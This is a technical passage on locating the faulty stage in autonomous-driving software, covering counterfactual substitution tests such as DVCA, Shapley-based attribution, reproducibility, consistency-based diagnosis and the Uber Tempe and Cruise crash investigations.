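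Giving the networks different inputs worked better. In another experiment, five networks each received a view of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The average correlation between their errors was about 0.25 even with ordinary training, and adding the penalty brought no further benefit. Each network alone was right 70% to 82% of the time, and their combined answer was right 89% of the time. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that the lowest correlations they measured would reduce the amount of test data needed by at most a factor of ten.

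Viewing a scene from different angles is a weak substitute for using different types of sensors, which measure different physical properties and may well have less correlated errors. BMW's system uses camera, lidar and radar channels for this reason. In the simplified design that Werling and colleagues describe, the developers train the channels on separate data and check the shared training software for errors. The car in this design makes an emergency stop if at least two channels request one.

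Werling and colleagues give an example in which the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. They estimate each sensor's failure probability cautiously, as (failures + 1)/(encounters + 2), and calculate that the vote fails 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of the time if the sensors are independent. Reaching the same estimate by testing the combined system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure. If each pair of sensors had a correlation of 0.01, the vote could fail up to 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ of the time, six times as often.

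Correlation between channels has a larger effect on requirements. For the car partly blocking the lane, the whole system may fail in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters, a rate that would take an estimated two million test runs to demonstrate directly. If three channels failed independently, each could fail once in about 2,400 encounters. With a correlation of 0.01 between each pair, each could fail only about once in 60,000 encounters, according to the joint-failure formula.

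## Finding the responsible stage by substituting correct outputs in simulation

When a simulated drive ends in a collision, engineers can look for the cause by repeating the drive with one stage's output corrected and everything else left alone. If the collision no longer happens, that stage's errors were a cause of it. This is a counterfactual test because it shows what would have happened without the errors. Engineers don't have to decide how large an error must be to matter, since the later stages absorb or enlarge the error as they normally would.

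### Correcting outputs by hand

In *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes a manual version of the test. His example is a program that decides whether a photograph shows a Siamese cat. A detector crops the picture around the cat, and a classifier then judges the breed. Looking at the cropped picture is often enough to explain a mistake. If the detector has cropped a pile of rocks, the classifier was right to answer that it contains no Siamese cat, and the mistake is the detector's. If the detector made 90 out of 100 mistakes, the team should work on the detector, and the team already has those 90 examples to study.

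A badly cropped picture that still shows part of the cat is harder to judge, because a skilled person might have recognised the breed anyway. Ng's solution is to draw the correct box by hand and run the classifier on it. For a pipeline with three components, A, B and C, the procedure is:

1. Correct A's output and run B and C on it. If the final result is now right, attribute the mistake to A.
2. Otherwise, correct B's output and run C. If the result is now right, attribute the mistake to B.
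3. Otherwise, attribute the mistake to C.

Errors not attributed to the earlier components are attributed to C, even if C did as well as it could with its inputs. Ng describes a car whose planner knows only where the other cars and the pedestrians are. Even if both detectors and the planner each perform as well as a human given the same inputs, the car could still drive badly because the planner has no information about lane markings. The team should then add a lane detector instead of improving the planner.

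The two detectors in that car run in parallel, so an engineer could correct either one first. Ng concedes that the order may change the results slightly, but thinks any order gives good enough guidance on what to improve. Ng's lecture slides apply the same idea to the accuracy of a face-recognition system, correcting one more component at each step. Accuracy starts at 85% and rises to 85.1% with correct background removal, 91% with correct face detection and 95% with correct eye location. Correcting the remaining components brings it to 100%. Each gain depends on the corrections already made, so correcting eye location first might have added more or less than four points.

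### Ideal substitutes from the simulator

A car produces far too many messages for anyone to correct by hand. Wan and colleagues automated the test for Apollo with a tool called DVCA, short for driving violation cause analysis. It investigates collisions, traffic violations and failures to reach the destination. The simulator already holds the true state of the world, so DVCA can replace a stage's messages with ideal substitutes:

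- **Perception:** the simulator's own list of objects.
- **Localization:** the car's true position.
- **Prediction:** the paths that the scenario's script sets for the other road users.
- **Control:** the simulator moves the car exactly along the planned trajectory, without using the steering or brakes.

Planning has no ideal substitute, because no known algorithm always finds the best trajectory in the time available. DVCA therefore identifies planning faults by elimination:

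1. Correct prediction, localization and control together. If the violation still happens, attribute it to planning.
2. Otherwise, correct perception alone, then prediction alone, then control alone, then localization alone. Stop at the first correction that prevents the violation, and attribute the violation to that stage.
3. Search that stage's messages for the one a developer should examine.

The first step can leave perception uncorrected because correct predictions also compensate for perception errors. These predictions come from the script, so they include a pedestrian even if the detector missed her. The second step therefore has to try correcting perception before prediction. Otherwise, correct predictions would prevent most crashes caused by missed objects, and the prediction team would receive the detector's faults.

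Traffic lights are an exception in Apollo because the planner receives their state directly from perception (Huai, Chen and colleagues, *DeFT*, 2026). If perception reports a red light as green, correcting the predictions doesn't prevent the resulting crash, so the first step would attribute it to planning unless the engineer corrected the traffic-light messages too.

In the third step, DVCA finds the message by searching for the last moment at which switching to correct outputs would still have prevented the violation. Suppose the car hits a pedestrian after 60 seconds and the responsible stage is perception. The tool repeats the drive and switches to ideal perception after 30 seconds. If that prevents the crash, it tries 45 seconds, and if not, it tries 15. Each run halves the remaining interval, so about ten runs can search 600 messages. This binary search works only if an earlier switch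 always prevents the violation whenever a later one does, which is plausible but not certain in a closed loop.

Wan and colleagues chose the last such message because detectors and predictors do better as the car gets closer to a pedestrian, and an early miss is harmless if the detector finds the pedestrian in time. Planning gets harder as the car approaches, since no plan can prevent a collision once the pedestrian is within the car's braking distance. For planning faults, the tool therefore reports the first planned trajectory that breaks a rule.

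If the fault is in written code, developers can use the message to find the faulty lines. In one case, Apollo stopped for two obstacles entirely outside its lane. Wan and colleagues compared the code that ran during the planner's mistake with the code that ran in a similar situation without a violation. This narrowed the search from about 400,000 lines to 53, including the check on whether the car had room to pass. A learned component has no faulty line, so its developers can instead label the input correctly and use it for retraining.

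### The faults used to test DVCA

Wan and colleagues tested DVCA on 47 failures, eight of which came from real programming bugs. They reconstructed six of these by searching 9,711 code changes on GitHub for fixes to driving violations, and took the other two from an earlier study. They created the remaining 39 failures by altering messages, for example by deleting an object or shifting its position, in five kinds of collision based on US crash reports.

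| Fault | Failures | Correct stage found | Correct message found | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs in planning | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2–4 |
| Real bug in perception | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Altered perception messages | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 on average |
| Altered prediction messages | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 on average |
| Altered planning messages | 11 | 11 | 11 | 3 on average |
| Altered control messages | 5 | 5 | 4 | 20 on average |
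| Altered localization messages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

DVCA found the right stage in all 47 cases and the right message in 46. The paper gives the message-level accuracy as over 98%, although 46 out of 47 is 97.9%. In the other case, the reported message was less than a second away from the faulty one. The analysis took about 20 minutes or less, whereas an experienced researcher on the team often needed half a day or more to understand a single drive.

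None of the 47 faults was a mistake made by a trained network. The perception bug was an error in the code. The altered messages imitate a detector's misses and position errors, but the researchers chose the timing and size of each error. A real detector can miss one object, misplace another and report one that isn't there, all within the same second, and the benchmark doesn't show how DVCA would perform in that case.

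The real bugs are also too few and too similar to prove much. A tool that always answered "planning" would have been right about seven of the eight. Even if the eight were a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 31%. Each fault in the benchmark was confined to one stage, so the results don't show what happens when two stages are at fault.

### When two stages err

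Wan and colleagues acknowledge that DVCA assumes a single faulty stage, and argue that this is usually true. They estimate that a particular bug has less than a 1 in 18,000 chance of appearing in a given mile, because Waymo's cars had driven up to 18,000 miles without a disengagement. Two independent bugs would therefore appear in the same mile less than once every 324 million miles.

This argument holds only if the faults are independent. By the joint-failure formula, a correlation of only 0.01 means that when one fault occurs, the other occurs about one time in 100 instead of one in 18,000. The argument also counts only faults that can cause a failure alone. Small errors that are normally harmless are much more common, and two together can cause a crash.

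Suppose the planner leaves a gap of 0.6 metres when passing a cyclist. Perception places her 0.4 metres farther away than she is, and control lets the car drift 0.4 metres towards her. The car hits her because the errors add up to 0.8 metres, but correcting either one would have prevented the collision. DVCA tries correcting perception first, so it reports the perception error and not the drift.

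Now suppose each error is 0.7 metres, which is enough to cause the collision on its own. DVCA's first step rules out planning, because the car passes safely when predictions and control are both correct. In the second step, no single correction prevents the collision, because the other error remains, so the algorithm ends without naming a stage.

The planner might also be partly responsible. Errors of 0.4 metres could be within the error budget for perception and control, in which case the planner should have left a wider gap. DVCA rules out the planner if it avoids the crash when given perfect inputs, but no real stage will ever provide those. An engineer could instead substitute outputs that contain the largest errors the budget permits. If the car still crashes, either the planner or the budget needs to change.

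Elimination can also give the wrong answer when only one stage seems to be involved. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van five metres ahead, the crash may happen even with perfect inputs, and DVCA attributes it to planning although no planner could have prevented it. If the planner plans a turn too sharp for the tyres, ideal control executes it anyway, so DVCA attributes the failure to control.

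Wang and colleagues could trace only about a third of the collisions in their two searches to a single stage. In most of the others, several stages had erred before the collision. The number of such collisions may overstate how often causes combine, because a stage can err without contributing to the crash. To get clearer cases, they built a tool that looks for collisions preceded by errors in only one stage. It found an average of 217, compared with 79 for the best existing method. These collisions are convenient for debugging, but a team that studied only them would miss those with joint causes.

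### Sharing the blame for 100 failures

If failures often involve two stages, engineers can correct the stages separately and together. Suppose a team has 100 failed drives, and a second correction never undoes the benefit of the first. Correcting perception alone prevents 45 failures, correcting localization alone prevents 15, and correcting both prevents 70.

Correcting perception alone or localization alone prevents at most 45 + 15 = 60 different failures, so at least 10 need both corrections. The number is higher if some failures can be prevented by either correction alone, and it reaches 25 if correcting perception also prevents all 15 failures that correcting localization prevents.

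The shares depend on the procedure:

| Procedure | Perception | Localization | Not attributed to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct perception, then add localization | 45 | 25 | 30 |
| Correct localization, then add perception | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Correct one at a time, with no overlap | 45 | 15 | 40 |
| Shapley value | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The Shapley value, which averages a stage's contribution over every order in which the stages can be corrected, attributes (45 + 55)/2 = 50 failures to perception and (15 + 25)/2 = 20 to localization. The 30 failures that remain when both stages are correct either involve other stages or are ones that no stage could have prevented.

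These shares divide the failures fairly, but they don't predict how many failures a repair would prevent. Perception's share is 50 failures, but perfecting perception alone would prevent only 45. The Shapley value also splits a failure equally between the two stages whether either correction alone would prevent it or both are necessary. In the first case the team can make whichever repair is easier, but in the second it must make both to prevent the failure. It is therefore worth recording which combinations of corrections prevented each failure, as well as the totals.

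The number of combinations doubles with each stage that has an ideal substitute. Four such stages give 16 combinations, or 12 if correct predictions make correct perception unnecessary. Running each of the 12 ten times for each of 100 failures takes 12,000 simulated drives, or 200 to 400 hours if each drive lasts one or two minutes.

### Corrections that make the system worse

Correcting a stage can also make the system perform worse, because later components may have adapted to the errors of earlier ones. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) reports this in a system that captions photographs. A detector lists words for what the picture shows, a language model uses them to write possible captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker picks the best one. The researchers paid people online to correct each component's output for 1,000 pictures and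 to judge the final captions.

| Output corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities and objects | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, the opposite of what the designers had expected. Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse. The difference is only seven captions in 1,000 and could be chance, but individual pictures show how a correction can make a caption worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. With the corrected list, the language model gave a bear in glasses such a low probability that it wrote about a person instead.

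Nushi and colleagues did not retrain the later components after making the corrections, and retraining might seem the obvious remedy. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that it can be insufficient. They studied a system that estimates distances from a pair of cameras and passes the resulting 3D points to separate detectors for cars and pedestrians. They replaced the distance estimator with a more accurate one and retrained both detectors. The table gives average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, for one of the two detector designs they tried:

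| Distance estimator | Error | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.28 | 39.91 | 34.42 |
| More accurate | 1.21 | 38.75 | 27.64 |
| Perfect | 0 | 68.06 | 55.19 |

With the other design, precision for cars also fell by about one point, while precision for pedestrians hardly changed.

The new estimator was better within 20 metres but worse beyond that. Most cars were farther away, so the car detector received worse data despite the lower average error. The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new estimates were better. Wu and colleagues suggest that noisy points from distant pedestrians had made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new estimator raised precision from 30.53 to 34.20, still below the original system's 34.42.

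They also describe how an improvement can do harm when two earlier components make opposite errors. If a later component has learned to combine their outputs so that the errors cancel out, correcting one error removes information the later component needs.

Perfect distance estimates could raise the car detector's precision by 28 points, but the actual improvement to the estimates lowered it. A test with ideal outputs therefore measures the total effect of a stage's errors, and the team still has to run the whole system to find out whether a particular new version of that stage helps. Nushi and colleagues suggest an intermediate test that applies only some of the corrections, since no team can build a flawless component.

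Later work on driving is consistent with this. Zhu and colleagues tested a learned planner in 2026 that did better with the output of most of the detectors than with the true objects. If a planner has adapted to imperfect perception, a failure caused by a perception error may persist even after an engineer corrects the perception output.

Engineers should therefore also repeat some successful drives with the ideal substitute. Suppose correct perception prevents 45 of 100 failures but causes failures in 1% of the 10,000 drives that had gone well. Those 100 new failures would outnumber the 45 prevented, and the planner would need retraining before better perception was worth having.

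### Failures that do not repeat

A counterfactual test compares two runs, but their results can differ even when nothing is changed between them. Huai and colleagues used eight test generators to produce 6,158 scenarios for Apollo, of which 658 ended in a collision. When they reran each of those 658 scenarios nine times, each round reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions, and only 471 (72%) happened every time.

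If an engineer corrects a stage that had nothing to do with these collisions and reruns each one once, about one in eight will disappear anyway. Among the 187 that didn't always recur, between a third and a half disappeared in each round. If a planning fault happens not to recur in DVCA's first step, the tool would wrongly rule out planning. Wan and colleagues suspect random variation caused their one wrong message, and suggest repeating each run and combining the results.

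The rarer the failure, the more times the engineer needs to repeat the corrected run. In one of Huai and colleagues' scenarios, Apollo turned left from a lane meant for going straight and hit a car waiting at the lights, but only in 4 of 20 runs. A correction that did nothing would still have an 80% chance of passing each run, so it takes 14 passes in a row to bring the chance of being misled below 5% (0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04). The engineer also needs a similar number of uncorrected runs to estimate the original failure rate.

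Much of this variation comes from timing. Apollo's planner always produces the same output from the same input, but small delays determine which messages have arrived when it starts to calculate. DeFT, the method that Huai and colleagues propose, works out afterwards which messages the planner used:

1. Record the messages that the stages exchange during the drive.
2. For each planned trajectory, rule out messages sent after it. The planner must have read its input between the prediction message that triggered the calculation and the publication of the trajectory.
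3. Choose a likely set of inputs, favouring recent messages and never using one older than its counterpart in the previous calculation.
4. Run the planner alone on those inputs and compare its trajectory with the original.

DeFT exactly reproduced 224,888 of the 231,463 planned trajectories, or 97%. Rerunning the whole scenario reproduced 0.5% of them on average. DeFT also reproduced the faulty trajectory behind each of the 658 collisions every time. It does not slow the car's software, whereas recording the inputs inside the planner made each calculation take 23% longer. Huai and colleagues also tried DeFT on Autoware, where most of the reproduced trajectories matched the originals exactly.

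DeFT makes the planner repeatable, but not the whole drive. If a developer changes the planner, DeFT can show whether it still produces the faulty trajectory, but not what would have happened next, because the recorded inputs don't respond to the new plan. DeFT also attributes a collision to planning if the car followed a planned trajectory into it. This separates planning faults from control faults, but not from prediction faults, because the planner may have chosen that trajectory after receiving a wrong prediction. As a repeatable counterfactual test of a single decision, an engineer could correct the prediction in the reconstructed input and rerun the planner to see whether it still chose the faulty trajectory.

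### Simulated and real sensor data

The method also depends on the simulator reproducing the failures that happen on real roads. If the simulator renders a pedestrian badly, the detector may miss her. The test can then correctly attribute the simulated crash to perception, but the team will spend its time on a fault that real cars don't have. Conversely, a detector that would miss a pedestrian on a real street at night may find her in a clean simulated image, which leaves no failure to investigate.

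Wan and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, so their results don't show how often errors in simulation match those on the road. Zhu and colleagues found that moving a detector to another real vehicle can change its errors greatly. Switching from real to simulated images could plausibly change them as much.

Engineers can avoid the problem by skipping the simulated images and adding errors from a real detector, or from a model of one, to the simulator's list of objects. They can then remove those errors and see whether the crash disappears. This tests how realistic errors affect the later stages, but the error model has to predict what the detector would output once the car moves differently.

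The other road users in DVCA's scenarios are also unrealistic, because they follow a script. If correct perception makes the car brake for a pedestrian, a scripted car behind may hit it where a human driver would have stopped. The tool would then still detect a violation, although the original one is gone. The script also makes it possible to define a correct output for prediction. If the other drivers reacted to the car, their paths would depend on what it did, and no single prediction would be right in advance.

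Engineers can change the surroundings in a simulation as well as the messages. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) looks for the causes of an accident by altering both physical and software parameters and running it again. In one example, a Tesla braked for a stop sign pictured on a roadside billboard. Removing the billboard would show that it triggered the braking, and correcting perception would show which stage had misread it.

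Both kinds of test need a scenario the team can rerun. For a crash on a real road, someone would first have to rebuild the scene in a simulator closely enough for the software to fail in the same way. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) avoids that work by diagnosing faults from only the incident recording.

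## Finding the responsible stage from recordings and after road incidents

After a road crash, engineers usually have a recording but can't repeat the drive with one stage's output corrected, so they have to look for inconsistencies, such as an output that does not follow from its input or two outputs that cannot both be right.

### Checking each component for consistency

Some of these checks need no ground truth because they compare two outputs of the same component. For example, a detector that finds a railway signal in a photograph should find it in the same place after a tester adds a little fog to the image. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation.

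Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, use these relations to score the components of a pipeline. The method reruns the components on recorded images, but nobody has to repeat the drive:

1. Run the system on an image and record every component's output.
2. Alter the image, for example by adding fog or blur, and run the system again.
3. Check whether each component's two outputs satisfy all of its relations.
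4. Count the run as a system failure if any component broke a relation.
5. Calculate how often each component broke a relation in the failed runs, and divide by the total for all components.

In symbols, the last step is

FC(i) = (failed runs in which component i broke a relation) / (all failed runs)

α(i) = FC(i) / Σ FC(j)

One relation requires each box in the altered picture to overlap the original box by more than 90%. If a box shrinks by 11%, the run counts as a "system failure", even if the train would have behaved the same way. The scores therefore measure how unstable a component is, and a team can't use them to measure harm.

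Chowdhury and D'Souza tested the method on a vision system for a railway maintenance vehicle. An object detector finds signs and signals, then calls one of five classifiers to read the details, such as the number on a speed sign. They altered pictures from a public set of railway scenes. Only two of the classifiers ever ran, so the zero scores of the other three show a lack of data and not reliability. These are some of the published scores:

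| Alteration | Object detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Motion blur | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.10 |

The detector has the highest score in every row, so it seems to be the component most sensitive to these changes. The paper presents the numbers as α scores, but the rows do not add up to 1 as the formula requires. The numbers are more likely to be the share of each component's outputs that broke a relation. If so, they can be used to rank the components by sensitivity but not to divide responsibility among them.

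The chosen relations also hide the most dangerous errors, which are missed objects. The detector fails if it reports something in the altered picture that it did not report in the original, but not if it reports less, so it could miss every signal in the fog and still pass. When the detector misses a sign and a classifier therefore doesn't run, the published algorithm counts the discrepancy against the classifier instead of the detector, and only if some other relation was violated in the same run. A team worried about misses would need a relation that requires the detector to keep finding the original objects.

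Even with better relations, the score shows association, not cause, and Chowdhury and D'Souza call it correlational. Suppose the detector breaks a relation in 80 of 100 failed runs and the speed-sign classifier in 60, but in 40 of those 60 the classifier went wrong only because the detector sent it a badly cropped sign. The formula assigns 57% of the responsibility to the detector and 43% to the classifier, although with correct crops the classifier would have broken its relation in only 20 runs. Feeding the classifier the original crop would separate the two causes, but that is the substitution test DVCA automates.

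They also checked the method on three image classifiers whose true accuracy they knew. Its estimates were within two percentage points of the true values. They report that it identified the worst of the three, a small custom network, but by the true labels that network was 80.0% accurate and another was 79.8% accurate. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but the check gives no evidence that the method ranks similar components correctly.

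### Reasoning from the log of one drive

A score of this kind needs many failed runs, and after a crash there is only one. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a tool called HINT that uses language models to work through the recording of a single failed drive in Apollo:

1. Formulas over signals such as speed and distance mark the moments when the failure happened. It may be a collision, a traffic violation or an unfinished trip.
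2. A program draws the scene from above, and a language model describes it in words.
3. A language model lists the modules that might be responsible and picks the likeliest.
4. A prepared script extracts that module's messages. The tool checks whether its output follows from its inputs, fits what later modules did and makes sense on the map.
5. A language model judges whether any inconsistency is the source of the failure, a consequence of an earlier error, a reaction that compensates for one, or a coincidence. It then drops or refines the suspicion, and the cycle repeats.

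In one real bug, Apollo waited behind a nearly stationary car that it had room to overtake. The error was in the prediction code, where a filter had thrown out the other car's more likely paths. The remaining forecast had the car moving into Apollo's way, so the planner chose to wait, which makes planning look responsible.

HINT identified the right module in eight of nine real bugs (88.9%). With so few cases, the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. Five of the nine bugs were in planning, so always choosing planning would have scored 56%.

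Zheng and colleagues found that HINT did better than two other approaches. ACAV, which works out a chain of causal events from the recording of an accident, was partly competitive on collisions, but its model does not cover traffic violations and unfinished trips well. The other approach follows MoDitector, the tool by Wang and colleagues, and flags a module whenever its output breaks a rule written for that module. Such rules also flag modules that worked correctly but received a bad message. Much of HINT's advantage seems to come from describing the scene, since without that step it found the right module in only three of the nine cases.

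HINT made few mistakes, and most of them confused neighbouring modules, especially when an earlier module's fault first became visible in planning or control. This is a basic weakness of working from a log, which contains the message that planning received and the plan it produced, but not the plan it would have produced from a better message.

The benchmark also included only the kinds of faults that suit this approach. Besides the nine real bugs, it contained 63 faults that the researchers put into control, planning and prediction code, such as reversed conditions, missing safety checks and wrong thresholds. It had no perception faults, and the failure always followed within five seconds of the faulty behaviour. HINT also assumes that one module is mainly responsible.

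HINT then looks for the faulty code inside the module. It infers from the documentation what each piece of code should do, separately infers from the code what it does, and compares the two. Given only the failure, it ranked the right class of code among its top five candidates for seven of the nine real bugs, while a general coding agent did so for five. Comparing documentation with code is of little use for a trained detector, because its behaviour is not fully specified in any document or written in readable code. For such a detector, a tool like HINT could at best identify the module, and its developers would have to find out which kinds of input it handles badly.

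### Which faults disagreement can identify

When two outputs disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement is not always enough to identify what. If the camera detector puts a pedestrian 40 metres away and the lidar detector puts her at 60, at least one is wrong, but an engineer can't tell which from those two distances alone. If the radar also puts her at 40 metres, and at most one of the three is wrong, then the lidar detector is wrong.

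Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, apply to perception a theory that computer engineers developed in the 1960s for finding faulty processors. They represent the system as a graph, in which the nodes are modules and the links are tests of whether the modules' outputs are consistent. A system is t-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty node, as long as no more than t are faulty. For n nodes, this requires

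n ≥ 2t + 1

and at least t tests of each node by other nodes.

To see why, suppose there are only 2t nodes, split into two groups of t, and each node agrees with its own group and disagrees with the other. The results look the same whichever group is faulty, so no algorithm can tell which one it is. Each node also needs at least t testers because, with fewer, all of them could be faulty, leaving no reliable test of that node.

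Three sensors can identify one fault but not two, which takes at least five sensors. In fog, the camera and the lidar may both miss a pedestrian whom the radar detects, and a majority vote would then blame the radar. When a common cause such as fog makes redundant sensors fail together, it also prevents investigators from finding the faulty ones afterwards.

Comparing outputs over time adds nodes to the graph. Two detectors observed for ten frames produce 20 outputs, so with enough tests an engineer could identify up to nine wrong ones. If one detector loses a pedestrian for three frames, those three outputs conflict with its own earlier and later outputs and with the other detector's. If it misses her in all ten frames, ten outputs are wrong, which exceeds that limit. Checks over time can therefore identify intermittent errors, but not a detector that fails to recognise a pedestrian under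 an umbrella for as long as she is in view.

A follow-up paper, *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), adds probabilistic and learned methods to the deterministic ones. These can give a best guess when logic alone is not enough, but the guess depends on assumptions or training examples about which faults are common. An engineer who has found the wrong output must still show that it affected the drive, because many wrong outputs do no harm.

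### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The following sequence comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

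| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
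| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Every time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. This fault came from a mismatch between two stages. Perception produced an unstable label, which is common at night, but prediction depended on a stable one.

All the classifications were wrong, so no vote among them could have produced the right one. But the label had changed from vehicle to bicycle by 2.6 seconds before impact, and since a vehicle can't turn into a bicycle, the labels alone showed that perception was unreliable. The car was then about 50 metres from the point of impact and, by a hand calculation, could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within the software's braking limits. A simple consistency check could have triggered that braking without identifying what was in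 the road.

The data support the erased history as one cause, but don't show that keeping the history would have been enough to save her. The software did keep it briefly, 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, and both times predicted that she would continue along the next lane, as it was built to predict for vehicles and bicycles. It also wasn't built to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

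Uber later replayed the sensor data through software from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company found that the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and would have begun to brake more than four seconds before impact. That version kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere, but it also contained other changes, so the replay can't separate their effects. Replaying the data through the old software, changed only to keep the history, would have been a more informative test.

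The planning stage also contributed to the crash. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms and give the operator time to take over. It also limited braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³. If a crash was unavoidable within those limits, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gently instead of braking fully. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

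Judging from the car's speed and distance, removing the one-second delay alone would probably have achieved little. Because braking could build up only slowly, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. The police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road. If it had braked that hard at once, it would have stopped in about 21 of the 22 metres available. The delay and the limits on braking therefore have to be judged together.

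Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with this system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test with a real car and a dummy, the car also avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB does not name any stage of the software and attributes the crash to the operator, who failed to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB lists as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their growing inattention, along with the pedestrian's crossing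 and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing between junctions, and their training covered such crossings. The NTSB could therefore conclude that the company should have anticipated the danger, whichever stage of its software failed that night.

The record does not support dividing responsibility into percentages. An attentive operator, Volvo's braking system or a correct prediction could each probably have prevented the death or made the impact much less severe. The NTSB does not assign fault, because its purpose is to prevent accidents. US law also bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

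### Cruise, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) published a root-cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, with much of the technical detail blacked out. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, takes this finding as a reminder that a system can be dangerous without such defects.

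Exponent's account of the dragging follows an error through several parts of the system:

1. Just before impact, the lidars could see little of the pedestrian except a raised leg. The tracking data did not match her true position.
2. The collision software used those data to locate the impact, and wrongly concluded that she had hit the side of the car.
3. For a side impact, the software was designed to pull over to the outermost lane. For a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop.
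4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the edge of that lane mislabelled. The software therefore rejected the spot where it had stopped and drove on.
5. The wheels began to turn at different speeds because of the trapped pedestrian. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car.

According to Exponent, the root cause of the dragging was that the car mistook the collision for a side impact, and the map error was a contributing factor. But if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was. If so, correcting either error would have prevented the dragging, and a counterfactual test would not rank one above the other. A team that reads only "root cause" might fix the collision software and leave the map error in place.

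The analysis is more convincing where it rules out an apparent cause, perception's intermittent classification of the pedestrian. After a collision, the software treats every object that isn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, so a correct label would have changed nothing. Exponent could establish this from the design without rerunning the crash.

Exponent's conclusion about the first impact is harder to accept. The main events were these:

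| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| 0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| 0.25 | The taxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |

Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. It nevertheless concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that deadline, which is a long time for a computer to react. The published text does not reconcile the two statements, though the redacted passages might.

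Exponent's comparison with human drivers is more consistent. The firm estimates that a person needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and more than another second to brake, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. This is relevant to the standard the taxi should meet, but it doesn't show which of its stages fell short.

The software had forecast paths for both the Nissan and the pedestrian, but checked them only for conflicts with the taxi's own path and never with each other. It could therefore have anticipated the first collision from information it already had. Koopman also notes that the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before the taxi arrived. That prediction was correct, but the planning decision to accelerate towards a person in a crosswalk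 was questionable, and Koopman considers it a possible breach of California's traffic rules.

Cruise's recall addressed a narrower problem. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the recall affected 950 vehicles, and Cruise described the defect as being in how the car behaved after a collision. That description covers the dragging but not the failure to anticipate that the Nissan would hit the pedestrian.

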